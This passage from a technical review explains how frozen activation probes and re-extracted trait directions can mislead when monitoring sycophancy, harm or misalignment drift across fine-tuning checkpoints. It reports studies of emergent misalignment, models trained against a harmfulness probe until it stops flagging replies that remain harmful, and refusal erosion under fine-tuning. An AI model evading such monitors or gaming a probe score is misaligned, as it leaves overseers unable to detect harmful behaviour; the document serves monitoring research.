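Tsatsos offers a similar explanation, that part of the rotation was in directions the probes don't measure. This is plausible, but the evidence is thin. The probes beat the prediction in all four distilled models, by 6 to 16 percentage points, but with only four values the p-value is 0.035. In the chat models, the results ranged from 7 points below the prediction to 8 above, so old probes may not generally lose less than the angle predicts.

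### Is a turn of 30 degrees a change in how the model represents harm?

Tsatsos tested whether the turn of 30 to 35 degrees after distillation was specific to the models' representation of harm by comparing it with the turns of 38 control directions, made in the same way from labels unrelated to safety. Thirty-five of these came from every possible division of the eight prompt groups into two sets of four. The other three came from whether a prompt begins with "How", whether it has a capitalised word after the first, and whether it is longer than the median.

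The control directions turned by similar amounts. In three of the distilled models, the harm direction turned slightly more than the directions for all 35 group splits, and in the fourth it turned less than all of them, each time by about 0.01 in cosine. The direction for prompt length turned more than the harm direction in every model. Distillation seems to turn directions by about this much whatever they represent. A developer who finds that the sycophancy direction has turned by 30 degrees should therefore check how far directions for formality or length have turned before concluding anything about sycophancy.

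The angle also depends on how the coordinates are scaled. A few coordinates of a language model's activations take very large values and dominate the raw cosine, so Tsatsos divided each coordinate by its standard deviation in the base model before measuring angles. For the distilled Qwen2.5-32B, the average cosine without this scaling is 0.976, or about 13 degrees, compared with about 31 degrees with it. The raw cosines also vary widely for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, from 0.63 to 0.99, or from 51 degrees to 8, depending only on which group of prompts Tsatsos held out. The developer therefore has to scale the coordinates, but scaling each model by its own standard deviations, instead of using the base model's for both, changes the cosines by at most 0.013.

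### A threshold can fail while the AUC holds

A probe can still rank texts well but flag far too many of them. At the default threshold, an estimated harm probability of one half, Tsatsos's probes flagged 29–42% of the harmless but alarming OR-Bench prompts in the base models and 38–68% in the distilled ones. The AUC on OR-Bench, which measures how well the probes rank toxic prompts above harmless ones, changed by no more than 0.042, so the toxic prompts' scores had probably risen too.

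Shire and Kim found the same failure with a stricter threshold. For the developer, this means a count of flagged replies is a poor measure of drift. If the old sycophancy probe flags twice as many replies at checkpoint 5, the replies may have become more flattering, or the probe's scores may have risen for all replies. A good AUC at checkpoint 5 doesn't show which happened.

Resetting the threshold on the new checkpoint solves this only for texts like those used to reset it. For each base model, Tsatsos chose a threshold that caught 90% of the unsafe prompts in XSTest. The same thresholds caught only 19% to 34% of the toxic prompts in OR-Bench, because those prompts score lower. The developer would need to reset the threshold on the kind of conversations the model actually has.

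### Does the average score track expression?

Nghiem and colleagues tested whether frozen directions can predict how a model will behave, which is a different task from separating two sets of labelled texts. They studied emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on narrow harmful material, such as insecure code, starts giving harmful answers to unrelated questions.

They fine-tuned four chat models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using LoRA, a cheap method that leaves the original weights alone and trains small matrices added to them. Besides sycophancy, their seven stored directions stand for honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, power-seeking, corrigibility (willingness to accept correction) and confidence. The drift score for trait $i$ is the movement of the mean activation on the 115 neutral prompts along the stored direction $d_0^{(i)}$, divided by the length of the original mean:

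$$\Delta s_t^{(i)}=\frac{(m_t-m_0)\cdot d_0^{(i)}}{\lVert m_0\rVert}.$$

The measure of behaviour was each checkpoint's answers to 72 open-ended questions, graded by GPT-4o. A checkpoint counted as dangerous if more than 6% of its gradable answers were misaligned, which means at least five answers if all 72 were gradable.

The seven scores don't directly give a misalignment rate, so Nghiem and colleagues fitted a random forest for each model, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, to predict the rate from the scores. They trained it on runs with four datasets: insecure code, bad medical advice, school mathematics, and a mostly harmless mixture with some compliance with harmful requests. They tested it on 468 checkpoints from runs with three other datasets. The monitor missed 4 of the 217 dangerous checkpoints and raised 5 false alarms.

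| What the monitor uses | Dangerous checkpoints missed | Safe checkpoints flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Seven trait scores, random forest | 1.8% | 2.0% |
| Seven trait scores, linear regression | 16.6% | 21.1% |
| Drift along one main axis | 18.9% | 4.8% |
| Drift along an "evil" persona vector | 3.7% | 25.5% |
| Seven axes found from the drift itself | 18.0% | 2.0% |
| Total length of the drift | 24.0% | 2.0% |
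| Training loss | 47.0% | 15.9% |

These error rates are good evidence that the directions still carried information about behaviour after fine-tuning. The choice of traits also mattered. The random forest missed 36.9% of the dangerous checkpoints when Nghiem and colleagues replaced the seven traits with seven unrelated ones, such as formality, humour and verbosity, and 43.9% when they used random directions.

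The result doesn't depend much on which model grades the answers. Gemini 2.5 Flash sorted the final checkpoints of all 36 test runs into dangerous and safe exactly as GPT-4o had. On a separate set of 140 prompts about the seven traits, another model's grades agreed with the monitor for 96.4% of checkpoints.

However, the same seven scores gave much worse results with linear regression, so a given rise in a score doesn't always mean the same rise in misbehaviour. The random forest also needs graded examples of dangerous checkpoints. When Nghiem and colleagues removed all the harmful-advice datasets from its training data but added data on reckless sports and number sequences, it missed 7.6% of the dangerous checkpoints in the advice runs. When they also removed the sports data, it missed 68.0%, including every dangerous checkpoint from three of the four models. For those three models, the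 remaining training data contained only three dangerous checkpoints, all from Llama.

The study also provides little evidence about any single trait. Nghiem and colleagues ask readers to treat the seven directions as one coordinate system rather than as seven separate behavioural probes. In the three models where they could rank the traits by usefulness, sycophancy was always among the bottom three. Their target was general misalignment, so the low ranking doesn't show that the sycophancy score failed to track sycophancy, but the developer can't cite the study as proof that it does.

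### Equal drift with different behaviour

The seven scores mostly moved together. One axis accounted for 78.6% of the variation in drift between fine-tuning runs, and moving along it meant less harmlessness and helpfulness and more power-seeking. Position on this axis can be badly wrong as a single measure of value drift. Nghiem and colleagues found two copies of Llama-3.1-8B at the same point on it, but one had a misalignment rate of 4.0%, which the study counts as safe, and the other had a rate of 29.2%, far above the study's limit.

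The direction of movement doesn't solve the problem either. In Llama and Gemma, training on ordinary mathematics problems moved the model in almost the same direction as training on bad medical advice, and only the size of the movement differed.

To separate harmful drift from the drift that any fine-tuning causes, Nghiem and colleagues fine-tuned two copies of each model, one on reckless replies to 1,000 prompts about extreme sports and the other on safety-conscious replies to the same prompts. In Llama, the safe replies caused 72% as much drift as the reckless ones, but the misalignment rate was 0% after the safe replies and 22.2% after the reckless ones. In Qwen, the safe replies caused 65% as much drift, and the rates were 0.5% and 7.4%, respectively. A developer who measured only the amount of drift would have seen a large change in both copies.

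The monitor that used all seven scores did much better. It predicted misalignment rates of 3.4% and 16.3% for the two Llama models. Across all 24 runs, it missed 6 of 96 dangerous checkpoints and wrongly flagged 2 of 216 safe ones. All six misses had true rates between 6% and 8.4%, so one or two different answers could have changed a checkpoint's label. The balance between the traits seems to predict behaviour better than the total distance does.

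Long training can also cause harmless drift, so an amount of drift that would be alarming at step 50 can be ordinary at step 600. Nghiem and colleagues fine-tuned the four models on ordinary instructions for 626 steps, and misalignment stayed below 6% throughout. A monitor that used only the position on the main axis wrongly flagged about 69% of the checkpoints. Giving the monitor the number of training steps and including a long harmless run in its training data removed all the false alarms in three models and nearly all in the fourth.

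Thresholds also failed in the extreme-sports comparison. A linear-regression version of the monitor ranked the Mistral checkpoints perfectly (AUC 1.000) but flagged all 45 safe ones. For Qwen, its AUC was 0.993, but it missed all 8 dangerous checkpoints. Rewording the prompts used to derive the trait directions had a similar but milder effect. The random forest's AUC fell only from 0.989 to 0.984, but the share of dangerous checkpoints it missed at the same threshold rose from 1.8% to 8.8%.

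Even at its best, the monitor gave little advance notice. Of 24 test runs that became dangerous, it flagged 16 at the same checkpoint as the behavioural test, 4 earlier and 4 later.

Every score measures movement away from checkpoint 0, so it can miss a problem that was already present there. When Nghiem and colleagues started from a model that was already misaligned, the monitor never raised an alarm. A developer whose checkpoint 0 already flatters users too much could see sycophancy scores near zero for a year.

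### Full fine-tuning changes what the level means

LoRA restricts how fine-tuning can change a model, whereas full fine-tuning updates every weight. Movement along the main axis built up over about 60 steps in the LoRA runs but levelled off within 10 in the full fine-tuning runs of Nghiem and colleagues. Once the movement in those full fine-tuning runs had levelled off, the position on the axis no longer showed how far misalignment had progressed.

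The monitor trained on LoRA runs still ranked checkpoints from full fine-tuning well, with an AUC of 0.93, but it predicted misalignment rates that were too low. At its usual threshold of 6%, it missed 83 of 382 dangerous checkpoints (21.7%) and raised no false alarms. Lowering the threshold to 3.5% would have cut the misses to 8.9%. Nghiem and colleagues found the lower threshold using graded answers, which a developer would use the monitor to avoid collecting.

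In these experiments, harmful data at least moved the models in nearly the same direction under both methods, but that doesn't always happen. Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, Inverting, and Preventing a Misalignment Persona*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 6,000 pieces of insecure code, once with LoRA and once with full fine-tuning. They measured each model's movement against one fixed misalignment direction, the difference between mean activations on misaligned and aligned answers.

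LoRA and full fine-tuning moved the model in opposite directions relative to the misalignment direction. After LoRA, the model's drift had a cosine of +0.11 with that direction, and 3.41% of its answers were misaligned. After full fine-tuning, the cosine was −0.10 and the misalignment rate was 0.34%. Repeating full fine-tuning with four random seeds gave a mean cosine of −0.073. These cosines are small, but random directions gave values close to zero.

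The sign of the movement matches the behaviour, but a control experiment weakens the support this gives to reading levels. When Drake and Eberstadt used secure code instead, LoRA produced almost no movement along the direction, but full fine-tuning again moved the model backwards, with a mean cosine of −0.065 over four seeds. The negative movement therefore came from the method and not from the insecure code, so the negative score is not evidence that full fine-tuning on insecure code improved the model's values.

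The comparison also depends on whether movement is measured as a distance or relative to the total movement. Activations moved +15.1 along the misalignment direction under the most restricted form of LoRA and −16.1 under full fine-tuning, which are similar distances in opposite directions. But full fine-tuning moved the activations about 1.75 times as far overall, so its cosine with the misalignment direction was only −0.10, compared with +0.17 for LoRA.

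This experiment is also not a pure test of a frozen probe, because Drake and Eberstadt derived their direction from models that LoRA had already made misaligned. The positive result for LoRA therefore partly follows from how they derived the direction. The results for full fine-tuning and for secure code don't have this problem. The contrast between misaligned and aligned answers does seem to exist before fine-tuning, since a classifier could tell them apart using the original base model's activations, with an AUC of about 0.89.

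A direction taken from one kind of misalignment may also measure another kind poorly. Drake and Eberstadt derived misalignment directions from models trained on insecure code or on bad medical, financial or sports advice. After correcting for the uneven spread of the activations, the code and medical directions had a cosine of 0.27, and all other pairs had cosines of 0.12 or less. Directions from repeated runs on the same insecure code had cosines of 0.75 to 0.84, so chance differences between runs can't explain such low values. A developer who stored only a direction for misalignment caused by insecure code could miss most of a change caused by bad financial advice.

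### When the probe's score is part of the training objective

In all these experiments, the probe was used only to measure the model. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* reports experiments in which models were fine-tuned to lower a harmfulness probe's score. In the runs with a frozen probe, the mean scores of harmful and harmless replies both fell, until the harmful mean crossed the fixed threshold and the probe stopped flagging harmful replies. The average harmfulness rating of the models' replies still stayed above 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 1.

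The activations still contained information about harmfulness after fine-tuning. A fresh linear probe reached an AUC of 0.88 on the fine-tuned Mistral model and 0.90 on the fine-tuned Llama model, about the same as before fine-tuning (0.88 and 0.89). The change in the frozen score was largely a baseline shift, but anyone who read the score as an absolute level would have concluded that the models had become less harmful. Once a score is used as a training target, a fall in it is no longer independent evidence about behaviour.

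The study also reports rotations of up to about 90 degrees between the weights of the first probe and those of a refitted probe. These come from different runs, in which the researchers refitted the probe after each update of the model. In the frozen-probe runs this angle is always zero because the probe's weights don't change, so we can't use it to tell whether the difference of means had turned.

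The angle between two classifiers' weights can also overstate how much the representation changed, because, as Tsatsos points out, classifiers can differ even when the underlying directions agree. In the distilled models, with each model's activations scaled by its own standard deviations, the weights of the old and new probes were 37 to 44 degrees apart, but the difference of means had turned by only 30 to 34 degrees.

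## How should the cosine similarity between re-extracted directions be read?

Suppose the developer re-extracts the sycophancy direction at checkpoint 5 and finds that its cosine with the direction from checkpoint 0 is 0.72, an angle of 44 degrees. The model may have changed how it represents sycophancy, but the same cosine can also result from using too few texts, a change in the scale of some coordinates, or a rotation that affected every direction in the model.

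### What the cosine leaves out

The cosine can stay at 1 even if the class gap narrows or the baseline shifts for all texts, as the table of five changes showed.

The cosine is also weak evidence of how similarly two models behave. Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, trained models to refuse harmful requests in three ways: by imitating good replies, by imitating replies that first reason about safety, and by ORPO, a method that learns from pairs of preferred and rejected replies. In the later layers of Gemma-2-9B, the refusal directions from plain imitation and ORPO had cosines of 0.72 to 0.8. Yet on one set of attacks, 31.0% succeeded against the plain imitation model and none against the ORPO model. Against the reasoning model, 7.9% succeeded, so the ORPO model behaved more like the reasoning model even though their refusal directions were less similar.

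Different directions can also have similar effects when researchers add them to a model's activations. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* compared vectors derived from seven types of prompt across 36 behaviours. Vectors for the same behaviour pointed in different directions but worked about equally well. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (Venkatesh and Kurapath, 2026) compared the difference of means with the main axis of variation in the activations, for five traits in two models. The cosines ranged from −0.54 to 0.32, but the effects on replies differed by less than 0.27 standard deviations. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because two vectors that both do very little will also have similar effects. The two vectors with a cosine of −0.54 would probably have pushed sentiment in opposite directions if they had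 affected it strongly.

Finally, a low cosine doesn't show that the old direction has stopped working. For example, the directions (1, 1) and (1, −1) are perpendicular, so their cosine is 0. But if texts vary independently on the two coordinates, with a standard deviation of 2 on the first and 1 on the second, the two sets of scores have a correlation of 0.6, because both scores rise with the first coordinate, where the texts vary most. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (2026) reports a real case, with directions that predict which replies people prefer. The directions learned from two datasets had a cosine of 0.033, but their scores had a correlation of 0.610.

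### Identical models can have different coordinates

A language model's last step multiplies the final layer's activation $h$ by a readout matrix $W$, which gives each token in the vocabulary a score. Choose any invertible matrix $M$, replace every activation $h$ with $Mh$, and replace $W$ with $WM^{-1}$. Then

$$(WM^{-1})(Mh)=Wh,$$

so every token gets the same score as before and the two models write the same text. If the readout includes a bias, the activations can also shift by a constant vector, because a change in the bias can cancel the shift.

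Lee and Kondor (2026) proved the converse in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*. If two models' final activations have the same number of dimensions and the models give identical scores on every input, then the final activations must differ only by an invertible affine map, which is an invertible matrix plus a constant shift. The theorem assumes that the activations span all the available dimensions and that the readout uses all of them. Identical outputs therefore determine the final activations only up to an affine map.

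Suppose $M$ is diag(1, 3), which leaves the first coordinate alone and triples the second. A difference of means of (1, 1) becomes (1, 3), and the cosine between them is

$$\frac{1\cdot1+1\cdot3}{\sqrt2\,\sqrt{10}}\approx0.89 .$$

Suppose also that a token's readout weights were (2, 3), so that an activation $(a, b)$ gave it a score of $2a+3b$. In the new model the activation is $(a, 3b)$ and the weights are (2, 1), so the score is still $2a+3b$. Both models flatter users equally often, but the developer would report a rotation of 27 degrees. The frozen probe would also be misleading, because the class gap along the old direction doubles from 1.41 to 2.83.

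The map diag(1, −1) turns the difference (1, 1) into (1, −1), and the cosine between the two is 0. For any two nonzero vectors, some invertible matrix turns the first into the second, so identical outputs alone put no limit on the cosine. Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024), in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, had already shown that in some linear models the cosines between learned embeddings are not unique.

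Real checkpoints don't have identical outputs, and what their similarity implies about the activations depends on how one measures it. In an approximate version of Lee and Kondor's theorem, nearly equal scores imply nearly linearly related activations, but nearly equal probabilities imply much less. *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2026) explains that the KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ, hardly responds to changes in very improbable tokens, even if those changes come with large changes in the activations. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (2025) constructs such a case by moving one label's readout vector and rotating only the activations of inputs for which that label is the most likely.

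### How far a shared history helps

Checkpoint 5 was trained from checkpoint 0's weights, unlike an arbitrary model that writes similar text. There is also no obvious reason for training to triple a coordinate and then adjust the readout to compensate. Checkpoints from one lineage should therefore largely share their coordinates.

The contrast with independently trained models supports this. Li and Ni (2026), in *Measured or Real?*, trained the same small image classifier from different random seeds and asked whether a given coordinate measured the same thing in each run. The reliability was 0.003, where 1 is perfect agreement. After they rotated the runs into alignment, it was 0.813 on images not used for the alignment. Tsatsos found that, even without alignment, activations on the same prompt had average cosines of 0.79 to 0.96 between base models and their distilled successors.

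The shared history makes a complete reshuffling of the coordinates unlikely, but it doesn't rule out gradual stretching or turning over a long training run. As Lee and Kondor point out, choosing one checkpoint as the reference doesn't make its coordinates part of the information it represents. Their theorem covers only the final layer, whereas trait directions usually come from middle layers, where later layers might compensate for changes that no affine map describes.

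A developer could align the checkpoints on neutral text before comparing directions, as Li and Ni did with images. This would remove an arbitrary change of coordinates, but it would also remove a real change in the sycophancy direction if the representations of neutral text rotated in the same way. It's therefore best to report the cosine both before and after alignment.

### A few large coordinates can decide the result

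The few very large coordinates in a language model's activations can keep the cosine similarity between two directions high even when the other coordinates have changed. Suppose there are three coordinates, with standard deviations of 20, 1 and 1, and the difference of means is (20, 3, 0) at checkpoint 0 and (20, 0, 3) at checkpoint 5. The raw cosine is 0.98. Dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation gives (1, 3, 0) and (1, 0, 3), and the cosine falls to 0.10. The coordinate that best separates the classes changed from the second to the third, which barely lowered the raw cosine.

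The raw cosine can also understate similarity. If the differences are (5, 3, 3) and (−5, 3, 3), the raw cosine is −0.16, but after scaling it is 0.99. The first coordinate has a standard deviation of 20, so a difference of 5 on it is small, and its sign may be due to chance.

This is why Tsatsos scaled both models by the base model's standard deviations. Scaling each checkpoint by its own standard deviations removes any change in the scale of a coordinate. It would undo the map diag(1, 3) and return the cosine to 1, but it wouldn't undo a general rotation of the activations. Cosines from different studies are therefore hard to compare unless each study reports its scaling.

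### Sampling noise sets a ceiling below 1

The developer has only a few hundred texts, so each difference of means contains an error. Write the measured difference as $\hat v_t=v_t+e_t$, where $v_t$ is the difference that unlimited texts would give and $e_t$ is the error. The reliability of the measured difference is the share of its squared length that isn't error:

$$R_t=\frac{\lVert v_t\rVert^2}{\lVert v_t\rVert^2+\mathbb{E}\lVert e_t\rVert^2}.$$

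If the errors at the two checkpoints are independent, they add length to both vectors but on average add nothing to their dot product. The observed cosine is then approximately

$$\cos(\hat v_0,\hat v_t)\approx\cos\theta_t\,\sqrt{R_0R_t}.$$

Even if the true direction hasn't turned at all, the expected cosine is only $\sqrt{R_0R_t}$, which is the noise ceiling.

The developer can estimate reliability by splitting the texts of one checkpoint into two halves, computing a direction from each half, and taking the cosine $r$ between them. Each half has only half the texts, so this underestimates the reliability of the full set. The Spearman–Brown formula corrects for that:

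$$R=\frac{2r}{1+r}.$$

If the halves agree at 0.67 at both checkpoints, the reliability of each full direction is 0.8, and the ceiling is also 0.8. If the two sets of errors are independent, correcting the developer's observed cosine of 0.72 gives 0.72/0.8 = 0.90, and the estimated rotation falls from 44 degrees to 26.

A single split is arbitrary, so researchers usually average over many. *Accuracy of Noise Ceiling Estimators for Brain Scores* (2026) describes this practice for comparisons between models and brain recordings. *Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models* (2026) applies the same idea to activation space, where it judges the cosine between two directions against split-half agreement instead of against 1.

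### How many texts are enough?

Varshney (2026), in *Cosine Similarity Is Not Evidence*, gives a formula for the expected agreement between two halves:

$$r\approx\frac{1}{1+4/\kappa},\qquad \kappa=\frac{n\rho^2}{d}.$$

Here $n$ is the number of texts per class, $d$ is the number of coordinates, and $\rho$ is the distance between the class means divided by the standard deviation of a single coordinate. For the full set, the Spearman–Brown correction gives $R\approx1/(1+2/\kappa)$.

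Varshney measured $\rho$ for 256 harmful and 256 harmless prompts in Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct and got values from 33 to 61, depending on the layer. Directions extracted from separate halves of the prompts had cosine similarities of 0.978 to 0.994, so noise had little effect. Flattering and candid replies to the same question may differ much less than harmful and harmless prompts do. If $\rho$ is 10, with 150 texts per class and 4,096 coordinates, the reliability is only 0.65. Two directions extracted from the same unchanged model, using fresh texts each time, would then be about 50 degrees apart. With 1,500 texts per class, the angle would be about 18 degrees.

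Noise can also make weaker separation look like rotation. In the example with 150 texts per class, suppose $\rho$ falls from 10 to 5 between the checkpoints while the true direction stays the same. The later direction's reliability falls to 0.31, and the ceiling on the cosine between the two checkpoints falls to 0.45. The developer would see what looks like a large rotation, although only the separation had changed. A developer who estimated reliability only at checkpoint 0 would miss the drop in the ceiling.

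The texts in the two halves must also be independent. In *Concept Direction Reliability Across Languages with Different Tokenizer Fertility*, Said, Oguntade and colleagues (2026) derived sentiment directions from 100 pairs of pleased and annoyed messages on 25 topics, and kept all four pairs on a topic in the same half. The developer should likewise keep all the flat-earth prompts in one half. Otherwise, the two directions may agree because both contain something about the flat earth.

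Said and colleagues used the last token's activation in four models and found that directions extracted from two halves of the data agreed at 0.74 to 0.87 in English but only 0.10 to 0.40 in Yoruba. Classifiers still detected sentiment in Yoruba better than chance, and in one model a classifier was right 62.5% of the time at a layer where the halves agreed at only 0.10. A probe can therefore work on a checkpoint whose re-extracted direction is mostly noise. High agreement also doesn't show that a direction represents sentiment. At one layer the halves agreed at 0.94, but the direction had a cosine of 0.997 with a direction for sentence length.

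When reliability is low, the corrected value can be badly wrong, because the correction divides by a number near zero. Li and Ni applied the same formula to correlations between two measures of how difficult images are to classify. In 70 of 100 image classes, it gave impossible correlations, greater than 1 in size, and the largest was about 24,000. They recommend correcting only if both reliabilities are significantly above zero, and then dividing by the upper ends of their confidence intervals, which gives a smaller correction. A developer whose halves agree at 0.1 would do better to collect more texts than to apply the correction.

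### The same prompts share their noise

The correction assumes that the errors at the two checkpoints are independent, but developers normally use the same prompts at both. Suppose the positive set happens to contain more questions about health than the negative set. Both directions then contain a little of the difference between health and other topics. This shared error raises the observed cosine, offsetting some of the reduction caused by noise, so dividing by the reliabilities overcorrects.

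In the extreme case, the developer runs the same texts through the same model twice. The observed cosine is 1, and correcting it for a reliability of 0.8 raises it to 1.25. Something similar happened when Varshney compared a model with a copy whose weights were rounded to 8 bits. The refusal directions had a cosine of 0.9999, but the halves within each model agreed at only about 0.983, so the usual correction would give about 1.009. Said and colleagues found the same problem with texts translated into English and back. In all fifteen comparisons, the cosine with the direction from the original texts exceeded the value the reliabilities predicted.

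The developer can avoid shared errors by comparing directions computed from different halves, A and B. This gives two cosines, one between A at checkpoint 0 and B at checkpoint 5, and the other between B at checkpoint 0 and A at checkpoint 5. The corrected cosine is the geometric mean of these two cosines divided by the geometric mean of the two within-checkpoint agreements. If the cosines between checkpoints are 0.60 and the agreements within them are 0.67, the corrected cosine is again 0.90. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) derives this correction for correlations between scores, assuming the errors are unrelated to the signal and to each other.

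Using the same texts still helps when the question is only whether anything moved, because much of the noise cancels. Varshney's test compares the observed cosine with the split-half agreement inside the changed model, and reports a rotation only if the cosine is more than two standard deviations below that agreement. A copy rounded to 4 bits failed the test, with a cosine of 0.965 and an agreement of 0.980 (standard deviation 0.005). The 8-bit copy passed, but the test can't detect a shortfall of less than about 0.01, so Varshney recommends reporting a pass as "no detected movement" rather than "preservation".

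### A bootstrap doesn't measure the same thing

Bootstrapping means drawing a new set of texts at random from the existing set, with replacement, and recomputing the direction. It's tempting to take the cosine between two such directions as the reliability, but it is too high. Both resamples come from the same original texts, so both directions contain the original error, and each adds a new error of about the same size. Their expected cosine is approximately

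$$\frac{\lVert v\rVert^2+\mathbb{E}\lVert e\rVert^2}{\lVert v\rVert^2+2\,\mathbb{E}\lVert e\rVert^2}=\frac{1}{2-R}.$$

With a true reliability of 0.8, the bootstrap cosine is 0.83, which is close. But if the two classes don't differ at all and the direction is pure noise, the bootstrap cosine is still 0.5, whereas the cosine between directions from separate halves would be about 0. Comparing each resample's direction with the one from the full set inflates the cosine further, to 0.71 for pure noise.

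### Random directions are too easy a comparison

The noise ceiling is the cosine to expect if the direction has not rotated. A second baseline is the cosine to expect between unrelated directions. For two random directions in $d$ dimensions, the cosine has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt d$. In 4,096 dimensions the standard deviation is about 0.016, so even a cosine of 0.1 is more than six standard deviations above zero.

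Beating this random baseline proves very little, because activations vary much more in some dimensions than in others, which makes differences between groups of real texts more alike than random vectors. If almost all the variation were spread evenly over 100 dimensions, the standard deviation of the cosine would be 0.1 instead of 0.016. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* compares its learned direction with 200 random ones and also measures how well the direction reproduces. The cosine between directions learned on different splits of the data was 0.865, far above the random baseline but below the agreement between runs with different random seeds on one split.

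The random baseline is also unsuitable for a developer comparing checkpoints, who already expects the sycophancy directions of a model and its successor to be related. The developer needs to know whether the sycophancy direction turned more than control directions, which are computed from labels unrelated to the trait. In the distilled models, the harm direction had turned by about as much as such controls.

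As a control, the developer can divide the texts into two groups at random, with equal numbers of flattering and candid replies in each. The difference between the groups doesn't represent any trait, but the cosine may still be high because the same texts tend to differ in the same ways at both checkpoints. If random divisions give cosines of about 0.9 and sycophancy gives 0.72, the sycophancy direction has turned more than the random ones. If both give 0.72, the turn isn't specific to sycophancy.

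A fair control has labels that are nearly unrelated to the trait's labels. Its direction should also be about as reliable as the trait direction, because a noisier direction will seem to turn more. Tsatsos checked both requirements and found that the control labels had correlations of at most 0.23 with the harm label, and that correcting for split-half noise changed no cosine by more than 0.03.

### Classifier weights turn differently from mean differences

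Cosines between the weights of refitted classifiers need a separate interpretation from cosines between differences of means. In the earlier example of the map diag(1, 3), if the original classifier had weights of (1, 1), parallel to the difference of means, the refitted classifier needs weights of (1, 1/3) to give every text the same score as before. The weights and the difference of means have each turned about 27 degrees in opposite directions and are now about 53 degrees apart, although every text's score is unchanged.

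A probe's weights are also noisier than a difference of means. With a few hundred texts and thousands of coordinates, many different weight vectors separate the training texts perfectly, and which one the classifier learns depends on the sample and the fitting settings. Said and colleagues compared the two kinds of direction on the same halves of the data, and the difference of means reproduced better in all 23 combinations of model, language and method that they could test. Before interpreting a cosine between the weights at two checkpoints, the developer would have to measure this noise by fitting the classifier twice on one checkpoint, with separate texts. Tsatsos didn't measure it, and therefore treats the cosines between old and new probe weights as lower bounds on agreement.

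### Small turns can add up

A developer who saves many checkpoints may compare each one with the one before. If every cosine is 0.98, the direction seems stable. But if each step turns the direction by the same angle, and each turn is perpendicular to the earlier ones, the cosines multiply. After fifty steps the cosine with the start is

$$0.98^{50}\approx0.36,$$

an angle of about 69 degrees. A frozen difference of means would keep only 36% of its class gap, assuming that the length of the difference hadn't changed.

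The total change from the original direction also depends on whether successive turns add up or cancel. A cosine of 0.98 between consecutive directions is a turn of about 11.5 degrees. After eight such turns the same way in one plane, the direction is roughly perpendicular to the original, and after sixteen it points roughly the opposite way. If the direction swings back and forth instead, it may never be more than about 11.5 degrees from the start.

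The cosines may reflect noise alone. If the true direction never moves, but each extraction uses fresh texts and has a reliability of 0.98, the cosine between any two checkpoints will be about 0.98. Under real drift, the cosine with checkpoint 0 keeps falling. The developer should therefore plot each checkpoint's cosine with the first checkpoint as well as with the previous one.

The cosine between directions from adjacent checkpoints also depends on how often the developer saves the model. If cosines multiply across successive checkpoints, saving ten times as often would raise an adjacent cosine of 0.98 to about 0.998 without any change in the training.

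### What high, middling and low cosines permit one to conclude

If the cosine is close to its noise ceiling, the average difference between the positive and negative texts points in nearly the same direction at both checkpoints, at least in the coordinates the developer chose. If the ceiling is also close to 1, rotation has only slightly narrowed the gap between the two sets of texts measured along the frozen difference-of-means direction. The developer can't conclude from the cosine that the model flatters users as often as before, or that the gap is as wide.

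Interpreting a middling cosine such as 0.72 requires both the ceiling and the control directions. If the ceiling is 0.75, noise explains nearly all of the shortfall from 1. If the ceiling is 0.98 and equally reliable control directions are also at about 0.72, the model's activations have changed in general. If the ceiling is 0.98 but the controls have stayed at 0.95, the change is specific to the sycophancy texts. It could be in how the model encodes sycophancy or in what the prompts evoke in it, and the cosine alone isn't enough to determine which.

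A cosine near zero is uninformative if either direction is unreliable. If both are reliable, the old difference-of-means direction no longer separates the class averages, and developers should stop using it as a frozen probe. A refitted probe may still separate the classes perfectly, and a frozen classifier with different weights may still work. A clearly negative cosine means that the old direction now puts the two averages in the wrong order. Swapped labels would have the same effect, so the developer should check for them before concluding that the model's values have reversed.

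## How far do re-extracted directions turn, and does behaviour follow?

Researchers who re-extract a direction at later checkpoints have mostly studied refusal, because refusals are easy to count. They take the difference between the mean activations on harmful and harmless prompts and call it the refusal direction. The name is slightly misleading, since the two sets of prompts differ in what the user asks for, not in how the model replies. A model that stopped refusing harmful requests could still recognise them, and its refusal direction might then hardly turn.

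### Refusal directions turn fastest at the start of fine-tuning

Du, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Anchoring Refusal Direction*, tracked the refusal direction during ordinary instruction tuning. They used LoRA to fine-tune chat versions of Llama-2-7B, Llama-3-8B and Qwen2-7B for ten epochs (passes through the data) on 10,000 general dialogues and 6,659 reasoning problems with worked solutions. None of the data was designed to weaken safety. At several checkpoints, they re-extracted the direction at every layer and measured its cosine similarity to the original model's direction at that layer.

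The direction turned most during the first epoch and much less during the last five. In the two Llama models, it turned further in later layers than in earlier ones. In Qwen2, it turned furthest in the middle layers, though it also turned a lot in the layers nearest the output. Over the same training, the average attack success rate across six sets of harmful prompts, most of them disguised to get past a model's refusals, rose from 6% to 61% in Llama-2, from 6% to 71% in Llama-3 and from 19% to 69% in Qwen2.

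This alone is weak evidence that the turn caused the decline, because almost everything in a model changes fastest at the start of fine-tuning, when its errors are largest. Du and colleagues had no control directions, so the refusal direction may have turned no further than a direction for sentence length would have. Tsatsos found roughly this for harm directions in distilled models.

### Did limiting the drift preserve refusal?

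Du and colleagues went on to intervene. They added a penalty to the training objective for any change in the model's scores along the original refusal direction:

$$\mathcal L=\mathcal L_{\text{task}}+\alpha\sum_{\ell,j}\Big|\big(h_t^{(\ell)}(x_j)-h_0^{(\ell)}(x_j)\big)\cdot d_0^{(\ell)}\Big| .$$

Here $\ell$ runs over the layers, $j$ runs over the tokens the model is learning to write, $d_0^{(\ell)}$ is the original direction at layer $\ell$, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty. In effect, they trained the model to keep a frozen probe's scores constant on the fine-tuning data.

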